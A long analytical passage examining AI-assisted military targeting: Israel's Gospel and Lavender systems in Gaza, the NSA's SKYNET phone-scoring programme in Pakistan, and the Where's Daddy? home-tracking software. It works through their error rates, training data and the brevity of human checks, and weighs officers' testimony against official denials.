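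Better checking might not have prevented most of the destruction. Sylvia argues that the army knew almost everything about conditions at its targets, that its lawyers had to approve every target, and that most of the civilian harm from air strikes was therefore intentional and accounted for. One of Abraham's sources similarly said that the army knew how many civilians would die in each home. On this view, the main cause was what commanders chose to permit, and the Gospel mattered because it gave them more targets to strike under those rules. Evidence that the software or its data was often wrong would weaken Sylvia's argument, but the army has released nothing that would let outsiders measure how often such errors occurred.

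### Warnings and the assumption of empty towers

Before October 2023, a strike on a tower normally began with an evacuation. The army telephoned residents, then fired a small munition at the roof as a final warning, a practice called roof knocking. An Israeli general described using it in the war of December 2008. One of Abraham's sources recalled that a full evacuation took two to three hours, and that officers watched drone footage to confirm that people were leaving. The source said planners did not worry about how many civilians a tower strike would harm, because they assumed the number would always be zero.

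The results in 2021 were consistent with that assumption. According to JINSA, Israel struck 20 high-rise towers that year without killing a civilian in them, and the chief of staff personally approved such targets. +972 Magazine counts only nine power targets in the same war, all of them high-rises, so the army may not have classified every tower as a power target. The retired officers also noted that the precautions meant giving up surprise, allowing fighters to escape, and tying up several surveillance aircraft over a single building, often for hours.

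A file from that period is safe to use only if the evacuation still takes place, because its expected death toll of zero assumes that everyone has left the tower. If the army keeps the file but drops the warning, the figure is badly wrong. Assessing each strike individually, as the army's rules require, should catch the error, provided that someone makes a new estimate.

Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters early in the war that the army no longer used roof knocking "where there is an enemy", and that the practice suited short rounds of fighting rather than a war. The old procedure would have been hard to sustain anyway at the scale of the bombing. The army struck 1,329 power targets in five days, or about 266 a day. If each had needed a two- or three-hour evacuation, 22 to 33 evacuations would have been under way at any moment, on average.

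Armies usually omit a warning to preserve surprise. That reason is strong when the target is a person, who will leave if warned, but much weaker when the target is a building, although a warned enemy may carry equipment out. An army that strikes an occupied tower without warning therefore needs another reason, such as an urgent threat, or it is targeting someone inside.

The army continued to give general warnings. On 13 October it told the 1.1 million residents of northern Gaza to move south. The army told +972 Magazine that it had warned people in more than 25,000 live phone conversations and through millions of recorded calls, text messages and leaflets. General warnings may reduce the number of people in an area, but those who stay are still civilians, and the residents of a particular tower do not learn from such warnings that a bomb will hit it in an hour.

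Abraham collected testimony about several strikes on residential blocks. On 25 October, according to residents, the army bombed the 12-storey al-Taj building in Gaza City without warning and buried about 120 people. Six days later it bombed the eight-storey al-Mohandseen building in the Nuseirat refugee camp, also reportedly without warning. Rescuers recovered 30 to 45 bodies on the first day, and journalists estimated that more than 150 people had died. Nuseirat is in the southern area where the army had told people from the north to go, and some of them were sheltering in the building. The army did not answer questions about specific attacks. Abraham assumed that the high-rises hit without warning were power targets, but nobody has established that they were, or whether the Gospel proposed them.

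## SKYNET: scoring phone users in Pakistan

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani mobile phone records for people who travelled and used their phones like al-Qaeda couriers. It scored people, not buildings, and as far as outsiders know, it gave leads to intelligence analysts rather than targets to drone crews. The Intercept (2015) revealed the programme by publishing slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The slides include the developers' own error rates for SKYNET, whereas the Israeli army has never published error rates for The Gospel.

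The NSA was interested in couriers because they could lead it to the people they worked for. The CIA had used calling patterns to track one courier, which helped it find Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan.

### What the software learned from

The more detailed set of slides, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), describes an experiment from June 2012. The analysts began with seven phone numbers, each paired with a SIM identity, that they attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to find phones that "behave similarly" among about 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The 55 million are phone identities rather than people, since one person may own several SIM cards and a family may share one.

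The analysts worked from metadata, which records when and where a phone was active and which other phones it contacted, but not what anyone said. The records came from major Pakistani telecoms companies, according to a second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015).

The analysts calculated 80 features for each phone from its metadata. Some described movement, such as how many different phone masts the phone had used, since the known couriers travelled more than most people. Others described calling habits, such as the average number of incoming calls a day. The second set of slides lists behaviour that SKYNET's wider searches looked for: rare use, incoming calls only, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips and visits to airports. Some of those searches also covered phones one or two contacts away from a known suspect, but the June 2012 experiment did not trace calls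 in this way.

The analysts first averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. This worked badly, and a random forest did much better. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might test whether a phone used more than 30 masts in a week, and then whether it made fewer than two calls a day. The software chooses the questions that best separate the couriers from the other phones in its examples. It builds each tree from a different random selection of examples and features, so that the trees make different mistakes. Every tree then classifies a new phone, and the share of trees that classify it as a courier's can serve as its score.

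The analysts tested the method by hiding each of the seven courier pairs in turn, training the software on the other six and on 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checking whether it could find the hidden pair. They reported very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At the threshold that missed half the couriers, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary phones.

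The analysts then added more examples. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from the matching reports, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

### Working out the false alarms

Nobody outside the NSA knows how many courier phones there were, so the last column of this table assumes 100.

| Method | False alarm rate when it finds half the couriers | False alarms among 55 million phones | Precision, assuming 100 courier phones |
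|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the couriers' average, all features | 20% | 11,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% |

The best version would flag 50 of the 100 courier phones and 4,400 phones belonging to innocent people, so about 1 per cent of the flagged phones would be couriers' phones. It would still classify more than 99.99 per cent of all phones correctly.

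The result depends on the assumed number of couriers. With 1,000 courier phones, precision would rise to about 10 per cent, and with ten it would fall to about 0.1 per cent. If there were 100 and the NSA wanted half of its flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one phone in 1.1 million, nearly 90 times lower than the lowest false-positive rate in the slides. The same calculation applies, with a different base rate, to Lavender, a later Israeli system that also scores a population.

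Whether a list that is 99 per cent wrong is acceptable depends on what happens to the people on it. Such a list may still be useful for surveillance, because an analyst who picked a phone from it would have a one in 89 chance of finding a courier, compared with one in 550,000 for a phone picked at random.

The analysts also ran the software on all 55 million phones and examined the highest scores. Of the top 500, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had selected them for surveillance. A random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts took this to mean that they were on the right track, but the NSA monitors people for many reasons. The Intercept reported that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone labelled only "Sikh Extremist". The software seems to have found people of interest to the NSA, a much larger group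 than couriers.

### How reliable the error rates are

The best-known critic is Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He told the technology site Ars Technica that the NSA's assessment was "completely bullshit" if the agency had trained and tested the software on the same records, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016).

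That condition does not hold for the couriers, because the analysts hid each pair before testing on it, but it may hold for the innocent phones. The analysts used 100,000 random phones in training and measured false alarms on 100,000 phones, and it is unclear from the slides whether these were the same ones. If they were, the software had been trained to treat those phones as harmless, and it would probably make more mistakes on the rest of the population.

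Ball told SC Magazine, more broadly, that a random forest is a good algorithm, but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate. This criticism stands even if the analysts kept all their test data separate. Finding half of seven couriers means finding three or four, which could easily happen whether the true detection rate were one in five or four in five. The false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is only eight phones. With a count that small, sampling error alone means the true number of false alarms across Pakistan could be anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700.

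The seven may also have been too similar to one another. The second set of slides includes a rough map of one courier route, apparently between Waziristan, on the Afghan border, and the city of Faisalabad. If all seven phones belonged to the network using that route, the test showed only that its couriers resembled each other, not that the software could recognise a courier from another network, who might travel by different roads on different days.

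Using 80 features to describe seven examples is also risky. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, explain that more features bring more accidental correlations, which software can mistake for real patterns. If each feature were a coin toss, all seven couriers would match on any given feature one time in 64, so they would share about one of the 80 features by chance.

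Verhelst and colleagues also warn against enlarging such a small set with names from watch lists, because the software then learns the lists' mistakes. The NSA's extra examples carry a similar risk, because a number in a report about couriers might belong to a courier's cousin. The analysts also kept only the numbers with "interesting" travel, which built their existing idea of a courier into the examples.

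### Ahmad Zaidan

According to one slide, the highest-scoring phone user among those who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. It ranks only people who had made that journey, so others may have scored higher on the full list.

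Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden in person several times, and al-Qaeda had passed him recorded messages to broadcast. Letters from bin Laden's house support his account. In one, bin Laden discussed questions for a documentary Zaidan was planning, and in another he worried that someone might track Zaidan to a meeting. The US government declined to explain why it considered Zaidan a member.

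His high score may not have been a malfunction. The software measured how closely a phone's record resembled a courier's, and a reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to travel to many of the same places and may be equally careful with the phone. Metadata doesn't show why someone made a journey. The training data could not have helped much either, because a random 100,000 phones out of 55 million would include only about one in 550 of the country's journalists, aid workers and long-distance traders. It would therefore have contained very few innocent people who travel like couriers.

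The slide carries his number from a US database of suspected terrorists, which suggests that the government already had a file on him before SKYNET flagged him. An analyst who looked up the high-scoring phone would therefore have found an entry that seemed to confirm the score. But if officials had listed him because he met al-Qaeda's leaders, the score and the entry both resulted from his reporting, and neither confirmed the other.

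Such a mistake may even be useful for surveillance, since following an innocent journalist could lead to the people he interviews. The surveillance would seriously intrude on him and his sources, but a strike based on the same evidence would kill him.

### Whether a score led to a strike

No public evidence shows that the United States ordered a strike based on a SKYNET score alone. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the scores were more likely advisory, and that he expected, "or at least I would hope", that human analysts made the final decisions. That was an outsider's guess, but the slides give it some support. The second set of slides includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and decides which deserve attention. Analysts were to check whether a flagged phone regularly met others at its destination and whether a second phone travelled with it.

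These checks could remove some false alarms. A lorry driver who meets nobody of interest would probably drop off the list. But the checks use the same phone records as the score, so they would do little for someone like Zaidan, who did meet the people the NSA was looking for.

The death toll also makes automatic strikes implausible. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* put the total killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, fewer than the number of people SKYNET's best version would wrongly flag in one search. An agency that wants to find a courier's employer also has a reason to keep the courier alive.

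A score may still have contributed to a strike alongside other intelligence. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not describing SKYNET. Zaidan sued the US government because he believed his score had put him on its kill list. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Zaidan v. Trump*, dismissed his claim as speculation. The judge noted that he had not alleged that US forces had struck or targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. The court ruled only on his allegations and did not examine how the government used the scores. A second journalist's claim in the same case proceeded until a judge accepted the government's plea of state secrecy, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. The lawsuit therefore produced no evidence about how the government puts people on the kill list.

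### Named targets and signature strikes

Some commentators link software like SKYNET to "signature strikes", in which the attackers do not know who the targets are but judge from their behaviour that they belong to an armed group. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion piece in the Jordan Times, argues that a strike in Yemen almost certainly followed a software recommendation, because the United States had few human sources there and relied on intercepted signals. This is an inference, and the signatures officials have described are mostly things a drone camera can see.

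Before striking a named person, the attacker has to verify that the information in his file is correct and that the person in view is him. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* describes such a strike in Yemen in November 2002. US forces were following a vehicle they believed was carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner of the 2000 attack on the warship USS Cole. An NSA analyst who had listened to recordings of al-Harithi for years recognised his voice from the back seat on a satellite phone call, and the CIA then fired. Zenko counts this as a signature strike because the CIA did not know who else was in the car. It is better described as a strike on a named man that also killed five people nobody had identified, one of them a US citizen.

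SKYNET's suspects would have been especially hard to confirm without a recording of their voices. SKYNET counted frequent changes of SIM card and handset as suspicious, but these changes also make it harder to know who is holding a particular phone on the day of a strike.

According to Zenko, signature strikes began in Pakistan in early 2008, when the Bush administration stopped requiring operators to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking. When President Obama first learned of the practice, the CIA's deputy director reportedly told him that the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity, "but we don’t necessarily know who they are". Obama objected, but let the strikes continue.

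Since there is no name to confirm, verification means checking whether the objects are really weapons, whether the behaviour has an innocent explanation, and whether it would make these people lawful targets even if the observers are right about what they see. In 2013, ProPublica collected officials' examples of signatures, some of which would pass these checks much more easily than others. Unknown people assembling a car bomb come close to meeting the legal test for direct participation in hostilities, and more footage could show whether it is a bomb. Armed men driving towards Afghanistan are more ambiguous, because many civilians in the border region carry guns. A former US ambassador to Pakistan said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Confirming that a man fits this description would provide no evidence that he was fighting, and using it as a targeting rule would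 reverse the presumption of civilian status.

Officials told reporters that the strikes followed days of surveillance. Long observation helps if the observers look for signs that they are wrong, such as a wedding or children in the compound.

Checks after a strike were weaker still. Zenko quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The attackers did not know the men's names, so they would often have had trouble finding such proof.

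## Lavender: rating people in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that, according to officers who used it, gives almost every resident of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The public learned of it from Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had used AI to find people to kill. They said that the army bombed people in their homes because Lavender had marked them, whereas no public evidence ties a strike to a SKYNET score alone. The army says that Lavender is only a database, and denies having any AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

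### From a few dozen names to tens of thousands

In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom its rules allowed it to kill at home even if civilians were nearby. Before such a strike, according to +972 Magazine, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he was there. Officers could do this for a few dozen people. After the attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said the army did not know who the junior members were because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

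The officers said that Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost all of them from 1 to 100. People who share several features with known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad get a high rating. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said that the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar".

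At first, officers used the ratings only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

The figure of 37,000 counts people marked, not people attacked. Nobody has published a count of the strikes that began with a Lavender rating, though B. recalled that the army "took out thousands of people" with automated systems. The officers' accounts of the bombing do not fully agree. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said the army began to track everyone on Lavender's lists some weeks into the war, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior militants happened before the army approved automatic use of the lists.

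### Positive-unlabelled learning

Human Rights Watch thinks the scores come from positive-unlabelled learning, the method it also suspects The Gospel uses. The organization believes the tool "for finding new terrorists" in Unit 8200's 2023 presentation was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage of the presentation, the officer who gave it said the army first used the tool in May 2021, when it helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads.

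Most classifiers need examples of both of the things they have to tell apart. A spam filter, for instance, trains on messages that people have marked as spam and on messages that they have kept. An army has a list of people it is confident are militants, but it has no list of confirmed civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled, a group made up mostly of civilians that also includes the militants whom the army has not found. A simple version of the method works like this:

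1. Analysts supply a list of known militants.
2. The software assembles the same features for them and for everyone else, such as whom they call and how often they change phones.
3. It trains to tell the known militants from everyone else, treating everyone else for the time being as if they were civilians.
4. It scores each unlabelled person by how closely they resemble the known militants. Undiscovered militants should get high scores, because they share the same habits.
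5. Officers rank the results and choose a threshold.

The score at step 4 estimates the chance that a person is on the list of known militants, which is lower than the chance that the person is a militant. The programmers calculate the second chance by dividing the score by the share of all militants who are on the list. If a quarter of all militants are on the list, a score of 20 per cent means an 80 per cent chance of being a militant (0.20 ÷ 0.25).

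That division works only if the known militants are a fair sample of all militants, and B.'s remark suggests that they were not. An army that had not tracked junior members would mostly know the senior ones and those it already had reason to watch. Suppose it knows one in ten militants overall but half of the commanders, and the software gives a man whose habits resemble a commander's a 5 per cent chance of being on the list. Dividing by the overall share makes him 50 per cent likely to be a militant (0.05 ÷ 0.10), but the correct figure for someone of his type is 10 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.50).

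Unit 8200 may not have converted the scores into probabilities, since a ranking needs only their order. In that case, a rating of 80 would not mean an 80 per cent chance of anything. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, describe the rating as the probability of "membership in or closeness to" a militant group. Membership and closeness are very different. A fighter's mother is close to a militant group in a way that phone records can capture, but she has done nothing that would make her a lawful target.

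The features Lavender uses are also uncertain. The officers interviewed for the 2026 documentary *NAZA*, by Abraham and Rachel Szor, said that it draws on phone calls, movements and interactions, according to an AFP report in the Gulf Times. The commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, described a similar machine in a 2021 book, without naming Lavender. He gave more specific examples of features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and moving house often. These habits may set some militants apart in peacetime, but a change of address meant very little once the army had told everyone in northern Gaza to move south.

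Human Rights Watch says that the method relies to a large degree on "unsubstantiated guesswork", because so much of the data about a whole population is unconfirmed. That is a fair description of a score that nobody has checked. The guesses could still be mostly good, but to find out, somebody has to examine a sample of the flagged people by hand. The training data cannot be used for this check because it contains no confirmed civilians, so it cannot show how often the system flags civilians by mistake.

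### What the 90 per cent figure measures

According to the officers, before the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. This figure, which the officers called accuracy, is a measure of precision, because the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had flagged. It does not measure how many militants the system missed.

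If the 90 per cent figure held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were included by mistake. For a sample of 300 people, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300), or about 3.4 percentage points either way. Precision would then be roughly 86.6 to 93.4 per cent, and between about 2,400 and 5,000 people would have been marked by mistake. With a sample of 500, the margin would be 2.6 points.

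A precision of 90 per cent is not implausible, since fighters make up a far larger share of Gaza's population than al-Qaeda couriers did of Pakistan's phone users. The more serious doubt is what the staff counted as a correct answer. B. took the other 10 per cent to be people outside Hamas's military wing, but according to the investigation, the staff tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police. If the staff approved 270 people out of 300, and 30 of the 270 were police officers or civil defence workers, only 240 of the 300, or 80 per cent, would be members of the military wing. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include 7,400 people who were not.

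The true precision would also be lower if the staff judged each case from the same phone records the software used. The officers did not say which sources the staff consulted.

A different figure appears in the film *NAZA*, for which Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 Israeli intelligence officers and soldiers. According to Screen Daily, the film mentions a "15% error rate" that the army considered acceptable. It is unclear whether the rate refers to Lavender's lists or to something else, such as strikes on the wrong house. If it refers to the lists, 15% of 37,000 people would be 5,550 mistakes. Abraham told the magazine that the army knowingly killed civilians on a huge scale, and that this is a bigger issue than the errors. The army denies that it directs strikes at civilians.

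### Why precision falls when the threshold does

B. said that on days without enough high-scoring people, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more targets. A lower threshold adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be militants. If the ratings have any value, mistakes will be more common among these people than among those with higher scores.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20,000 people score above a strict threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants. The army then lowers the threshold, which adds 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are militants. Of the 37,000 names now on the list, 28,200 are correct, so precision has fallen to 76 per cent and the number of people listed by mistake has risen from 2,000 to 8,800. An officer who remembers only the original test would still believe that 90 per cent of the names are correct.

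None of the officers said what the threshold was when the staff drew their sample. If the staff sampled a shorter list than the one that reached 37,000, the 90 per cent figure does not apply to the longer list.

The number of militants also limits how precise such a long list can be. The IDF say that Hamas has "tens of thousands of militants". If Hamas and Islamic Jihad had 30,000 between them, a list of 37,000 would include at least 7,000 other people even if Lavender had found every militant, so its precision could not exceed 81 per cent. If they had 40,000, everyone on the list could be a militant.

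### Reported sources of error

Some of Lavender's mistakes began with its training data. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Among them were civil defence workers, whose work includes rescuing people from collapsed buildings. The source said this puts other civilians at risk too, because these workers communicate as civilians do and the software learns to treat civilian habits as signs of militancy across the whole population.

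Human Rights Watch worries that the labels could be too broad in another way, because Israeli military authorities have banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups".

Even a careful programmer would struggle to define a Hamas operative. One officer asked whether a man who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things" is an operative, and whether someone who used to belong still counts. The IDF's procedure limits lawful human targets to members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and people who directly participate in hostilities. A former member who has really left is neither, but his old calls and contacts may remain in the data for years. B. said that when the army used a broader definition, the system produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers", who helped the Hamas government but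 did not really endanger soldiers.

Lavender also sometimes mistakenly marked people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. It picked out militants' relatives and others whose communication patterns resembled those of militants. B. said the most common mistake happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man".

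The handed-on phone differs from the other errors because the system may have correctly rated the owner as a militant, but the army then attacked whoever was carrying his phone. Checking only whether a sample of people on the list belonged to Hamas could have missed such cases altogether, especially if the phone changed hands after the check. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, and the phones of 10 per cent of the actual militants had changed hands, only 81 per cent of the phones on the list would lead to a militant (0.9 × 0.9). This second source of error could have been large, because people constantly lost, lent and replaced their phones during the war.

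### The 20-second check

The officers said that before the army bombed the home of a supposed junior militant, the only required check on the person's identity was that the target was male. They believed there were no women in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. described spending about 20 seconds on each target, listening for a man's voice, and checking dozens of targets a day. "I had zero added value as a human ...", B. said. If the target was a man, B. could approve him, subject to an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill.

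| Reported or likely mistake | Would a check for a man's voice catch it? |
|---|---|
| A militant's phone is now with his wife or daughter | Yes |
| A militant's phone is now with his brother or adult son | No |
| A man has the same name and nickname as a militant | No |
| A male police officer or civil defence worker resembles the examples | No |
| A man left Hamas years ago | No |
| A militant's phone is now with a young boy | Perhaps, from the voice |

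Even the last row is doubtful, because one source said militants were normally over 17 but that this "was not a condition", and that Lavender had marked some minors.

The check's benefit depends on how many of the wrongly marked people were women. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 marked people, 900 are militants and 100 are not. If half of the 100 are women, the check removes 50 people and raises the share of militants from 90 to about 95 per cent. If all 100 are men, it removes nobody. Most of the mistakes the officers described involved men, whose voices could not show whether they were fighters.

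RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that such hurried reviews probably result from automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Those explanations fit officers who neglect a check they are required to make. The six officers said instead that the staff did fuller checks at first and deliberately dropped them, with the army's approval, once the system seemed to be right most of the time. If that is correct, training officers to be more sceptical would have changed little, because their superiors no longer required them to look at the evidence.

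The army may have had time for longer checks. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take the target factory's 300 or so soldiers a little over 15 days, working eight hours a day. They had other work, so it would have taken longer in practice, but even ten minutes per person would have let an officer look at the reasons for a rating or ask who was using the phone. Under Article 57, the army would need to show that such a delay was not feasible, which is hardest to do for a junior militant whom nobody had considered worth tracking before the war.

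The shortest vetting time that The Washington Post's source gave was three minutes, much longer than 20 seconds. Both accounts may be accurate if they describe different units, weeks or ranks. The officers who spoke to Abraham said the quick check was only for junior militants.

Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, their approval provides very little information about who is being killed. In the male check, the officer's approval added only one fact about the target, his sex.

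### The officers who defended the statistics

Some of the officers thought the army was right to rely on the ratings. B., who criticised much else about the bombing, said that the statistical approach had "proven itself", and trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October, but "the machine did it coldly", B. said.

This is a serious argument. An angry analyst with weak evidence might mark the wrong man more than 10 per cent of the time, and nobody would have measured it. Some people compare Lavender with a calm, unhurried expert, which the army did not have in October 2023. But the officers gave no error rate for human analysts, so there is no way to know whether the software did better. The argument is also only a reason to start with the rating instead of an analyst's hunch. An officer could do that and still examine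 the evidence for each person, which the army reportedly did not require.

Another officer defended the margin of error, arguing that an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that an army at war has to accept that it will sometimes attack the wrong person. But intelligence services usually know their enemy's senior commanders well, while by B.'s account the army knew almost nothing about junior militants, so the policy removed the checks from the cases where mistakes were most likely.

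The sample also gave only an average for the list, while the legal presumption of civilian status applies to each person separately. A list that averages 90 per cent can include people who are almost certainly militants and people for whom the odds are about even, and an officer who knows only the average cannot tell which are which. One source said the protocol was to go ahead even without certainty that the machine was right, because "statistically it's fine".

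### The army's account

The army rejected most of this as soon as it appeared. In a statement that the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army said that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and that it was not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. The army also denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

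The IDF have kept to this position. In the October 2026 version of their explanation, they describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence, and say that a person's presence in it can never be the sole basis for an attack. By this account, an analyst who is already investigating a man can use Lavender to see at once that three sources mention him, and can then judge what they are worth. Used in that way, it could reduce mistakes, for instance by showing that two men share a name.

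After the film *NAZA* appeared in September 2026, the army focused its response on the people interviewed in it. In its first statement, published on 11 September, the IDF said that nobody could verify who the interviewees were or even whether they had served. On 24 September a military official told i24NEWS, an Israeli broadcaster, that targeting has seven stages, and that the interviewees had all served in the first and had no access to the others. This was a more definite claim about people whose service the army had called unverifiable, though the army may have inferred it from what they said in the film.

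The army followed with a formal rebuttal on 1 October, saying that AI has never independently selected targets in the IDF and that only authorised intelligence officers identify them (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports a further complaint that the film cites no orders or records from the time and gives no dates or places for the strikes it describes. These omissions are a real weakness in the evidence. The 2024 investigation is stronger here because it names several strikes on senior commanders, but it does not identify any junior militant whom Lavender marked and the army then killed.

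### Where the accounts meet and where they conflict

Some of the dispute is about words. B. called the 37,000 people "potential human targets", and a list of potential targets is not a list of people whom the army has approved for attack. The army can therefore deny having a list of approved targets without denying that it has a list of potential ones. An army spokesman, Shoshani, drew this distinction on social media, saying that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. UPI (2024) questioned whether the distinction means much, since Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, and a database of supposed members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The distinction does matter if the officer and the commander examine the evidence, but it matters much less if the officer only listens to a voice for 20 seconds.

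Lavender should be classified as decision support even if it is called a database. RUSI notes that even a tool for creating targets would reasonably count as decision support, so both descriptions are of software that informs a human decision. *The use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the law of targeting* (Andersin, 2025) also analyses it as an AI decision-support system, alongside facial recognition. Facial recognition could help confirm that a man on camera is the man on the list, but it cannot show that he belonged on the list.

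The two sides' accounts of scale are also close. According to Opinio Juris, the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers. Sources who spoke separately to the London Review of Books confirmed that Lavender supplied lists of people for approval, which fits the officers' account and is hard to reconcile with a tool that only helps analysts look things up.

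The officers described a score for how likely each person was to be a militant, while the army says it has no AI system that tries to predict this. But in the 2023 lecture, one of the army's senior officers described a tool that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, and said that "we rank the results and determine the threshold". The army's denial and the officer's description could both be true if that tool was not Lavender and the army had stopped using it by April 2024, or if the army does not regard a ranking as a prediction. The army has not offered either explanation.

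The two accounts also conflict on the checks. The army points to binding directives that require an analyst to examine each case independently. The six officers said that the army gave sweeping approval to skip that examination for junior militants. Both accounts could be true if many officers had carelessly ignored the directives, but not if the army had officially exempted them. The order that granted the approval would settle the matter, as would records of how long officers spent on each file, but neither is public.

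The army's best argument is that intelligence officers see only part of the process. This argument is stronger for matters such as the choice of bomb or the final estimate of civilian deaths, which later stages can change. It is much weaker for who counts as a militant, because by the army's own description intelligence officers make that identification. A commander can ask for more evidence, but the published procedure does not require anyone at a later stage to establish again that the man is a fighter. People who worked at the first stage are therefore most likely to know how the army decided who was a militant.

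## Where's Daddy?: striking listed people in their homes

Where's Daddy? is Israeli software that tracks the phones of listed people and alerts an officer when one of them reaches a particular place, usually the family home, so that the army can bomb the person there. Abraham revealed both it and Lavender in an April 2024 investigation. Lavender rated people but did not locate them. Officers said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the army preferred to attack suspected militants at home.

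### From a name to a house

The officers described a process with roughly these steps:

1. Surveillance systems link each person to a family home, which they could do automatically because almost everyone in Gaza had one before the war.
2. An officer copies names from a target list into the tracking software.
3. The software follows thousands of phones at once and sends an alert when a listed person seems to be at home.
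4. An officer marks the house for bombing, subject to an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill.
5. Aircraft bomb the house, sometimes hours later. B., the senior officer, recalled the air force coming at 5 a.m. to bomb all the houses that officers had marked.

Officers first entered the names of several thousand people into the system, including Hamas's anti-tank operatives, members of its elite Nukhba force and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. They later added the people Lavender had marked. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to add. One recalled adding about 1,200 people, without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen. Another source described entering hundreds of names and waiting "to see who you can kill".

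Who died on a given night therefore depended partly on who went home, and civilians listed by mistake had less reason to stay away than fighters did. Suppose 90 per cent of the 1,000 people on a list are militants. Each militant is at home with a phone switched on one night in five, and each wrongly listed civilian four nights in five. On an average night, 180 militants and 80 civilians would set off alerts, so only 69 per cent of alerts would concern militants. These numbers are invented, but the effect is probably real, because many fighters could sleep in tunnels.

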